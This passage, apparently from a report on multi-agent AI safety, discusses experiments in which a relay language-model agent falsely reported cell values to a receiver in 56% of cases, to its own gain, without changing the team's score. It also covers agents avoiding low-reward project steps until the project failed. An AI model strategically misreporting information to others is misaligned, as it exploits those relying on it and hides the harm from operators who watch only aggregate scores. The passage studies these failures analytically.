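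The researchers ran the task eight times with four rounds each, which gave 128 reported values. Of these, 72 (56%) were false. The share of false values ranged from 37.5% to 75% across runs. The relay's most common false reports gave a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. The table shows one run.

| Round | Receiver's cell: reported value | Receiver's cell: true value | Relay's cell: reported value | Relay's cell: true value |
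|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In all four rounds, the receiver chose the cell with the highest reported value. Picking at random would produce that result in only 1 of 256 runs on average. The receiver's choices were sensible given the reports, but it earned 4 points while the relay earned 8. With honest reports, the receiver could have taken the better cell each time.

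In this run, each round offered one cell worth 2 and one worth 1, and the drones always took both, so the team scored the maximum of 12. An operator who monitored only the team's score would have noticed nothing wrong. The receiver's choices were harmful by its own score but not by the team's, so whether this counts as a failure depends on whose goal one applies, as with the two agents chasing coins.

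The next false report could have lost the receiver more points. In round 4, the relay also described a cell worth −1 as worth 1, and the receiver avoided it only because another cell seemed better. The 56% figure counts false reports whether or not anyone lost points because of them, so it doesn't measure how often they did harm.

Huang and colleagues call the misreporting strategic. The pattern in the table supports this, since random copying errors would not repeatedly leave the relay with the better cell, but the motive is still inferred. Both the false message and the receiver's response are on record, unlike in the reports on driverless cars. Of the seven risk factors Hammond and colleagues list, information asymmetry fits this case best.

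Agents can also block each other's progress without false information. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents had to divide a project's three steps among themselves. Each agent could claim one step, and the project succeeded only if every step had exactly one agent by the end of round five. The agents spoke in turn and could read earlier speakers' claims. Their prompts included a reward-seeking personality and a warning that the project would fail if any step was left unclaimed.

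In the hardest version, one step earned 5 points and the other two earned 1 point each, though all three took 4 units of time. All three runs failed. The agents put off the low-reward steps and waited for others to take them, although there were exactly as many agents as steps. This is similar to how the robots at the doorway kept yielding to one another.

Three runs is a small sample. Even if the true failure rate were only 50%, all three would fail one time in eight. It is also unclear how much the agents' messages contributed. An agent that tended to refuse badly paid work might have refused it for just as long without reading anything from the others. Huang and colleagues could have checked this by hiding the others' claims from one agent, the equivalent of masking.

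In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) analyses an incident in which about 1,200 agents shared a message board. Graber attributes the mass response to public discoveries by a few agents that made joining seem worthwhile, not to participants encouraging one another.

Most language-model agents that work together were not trained together. Developers usually take finished models and give each one a role in a prompt, as Huang and colleagues did. These agents therefore seldom face the problems of simultaneous learning, though some, such as the Engineer and Solver, are trained jointly. Unfamiliar partners still cause problems, as Hammond and colleagues found when they paired two models trained on different driving conventions. Agents can also change their behaviour during a conversation without further training, because each new message changes the text they respond to.
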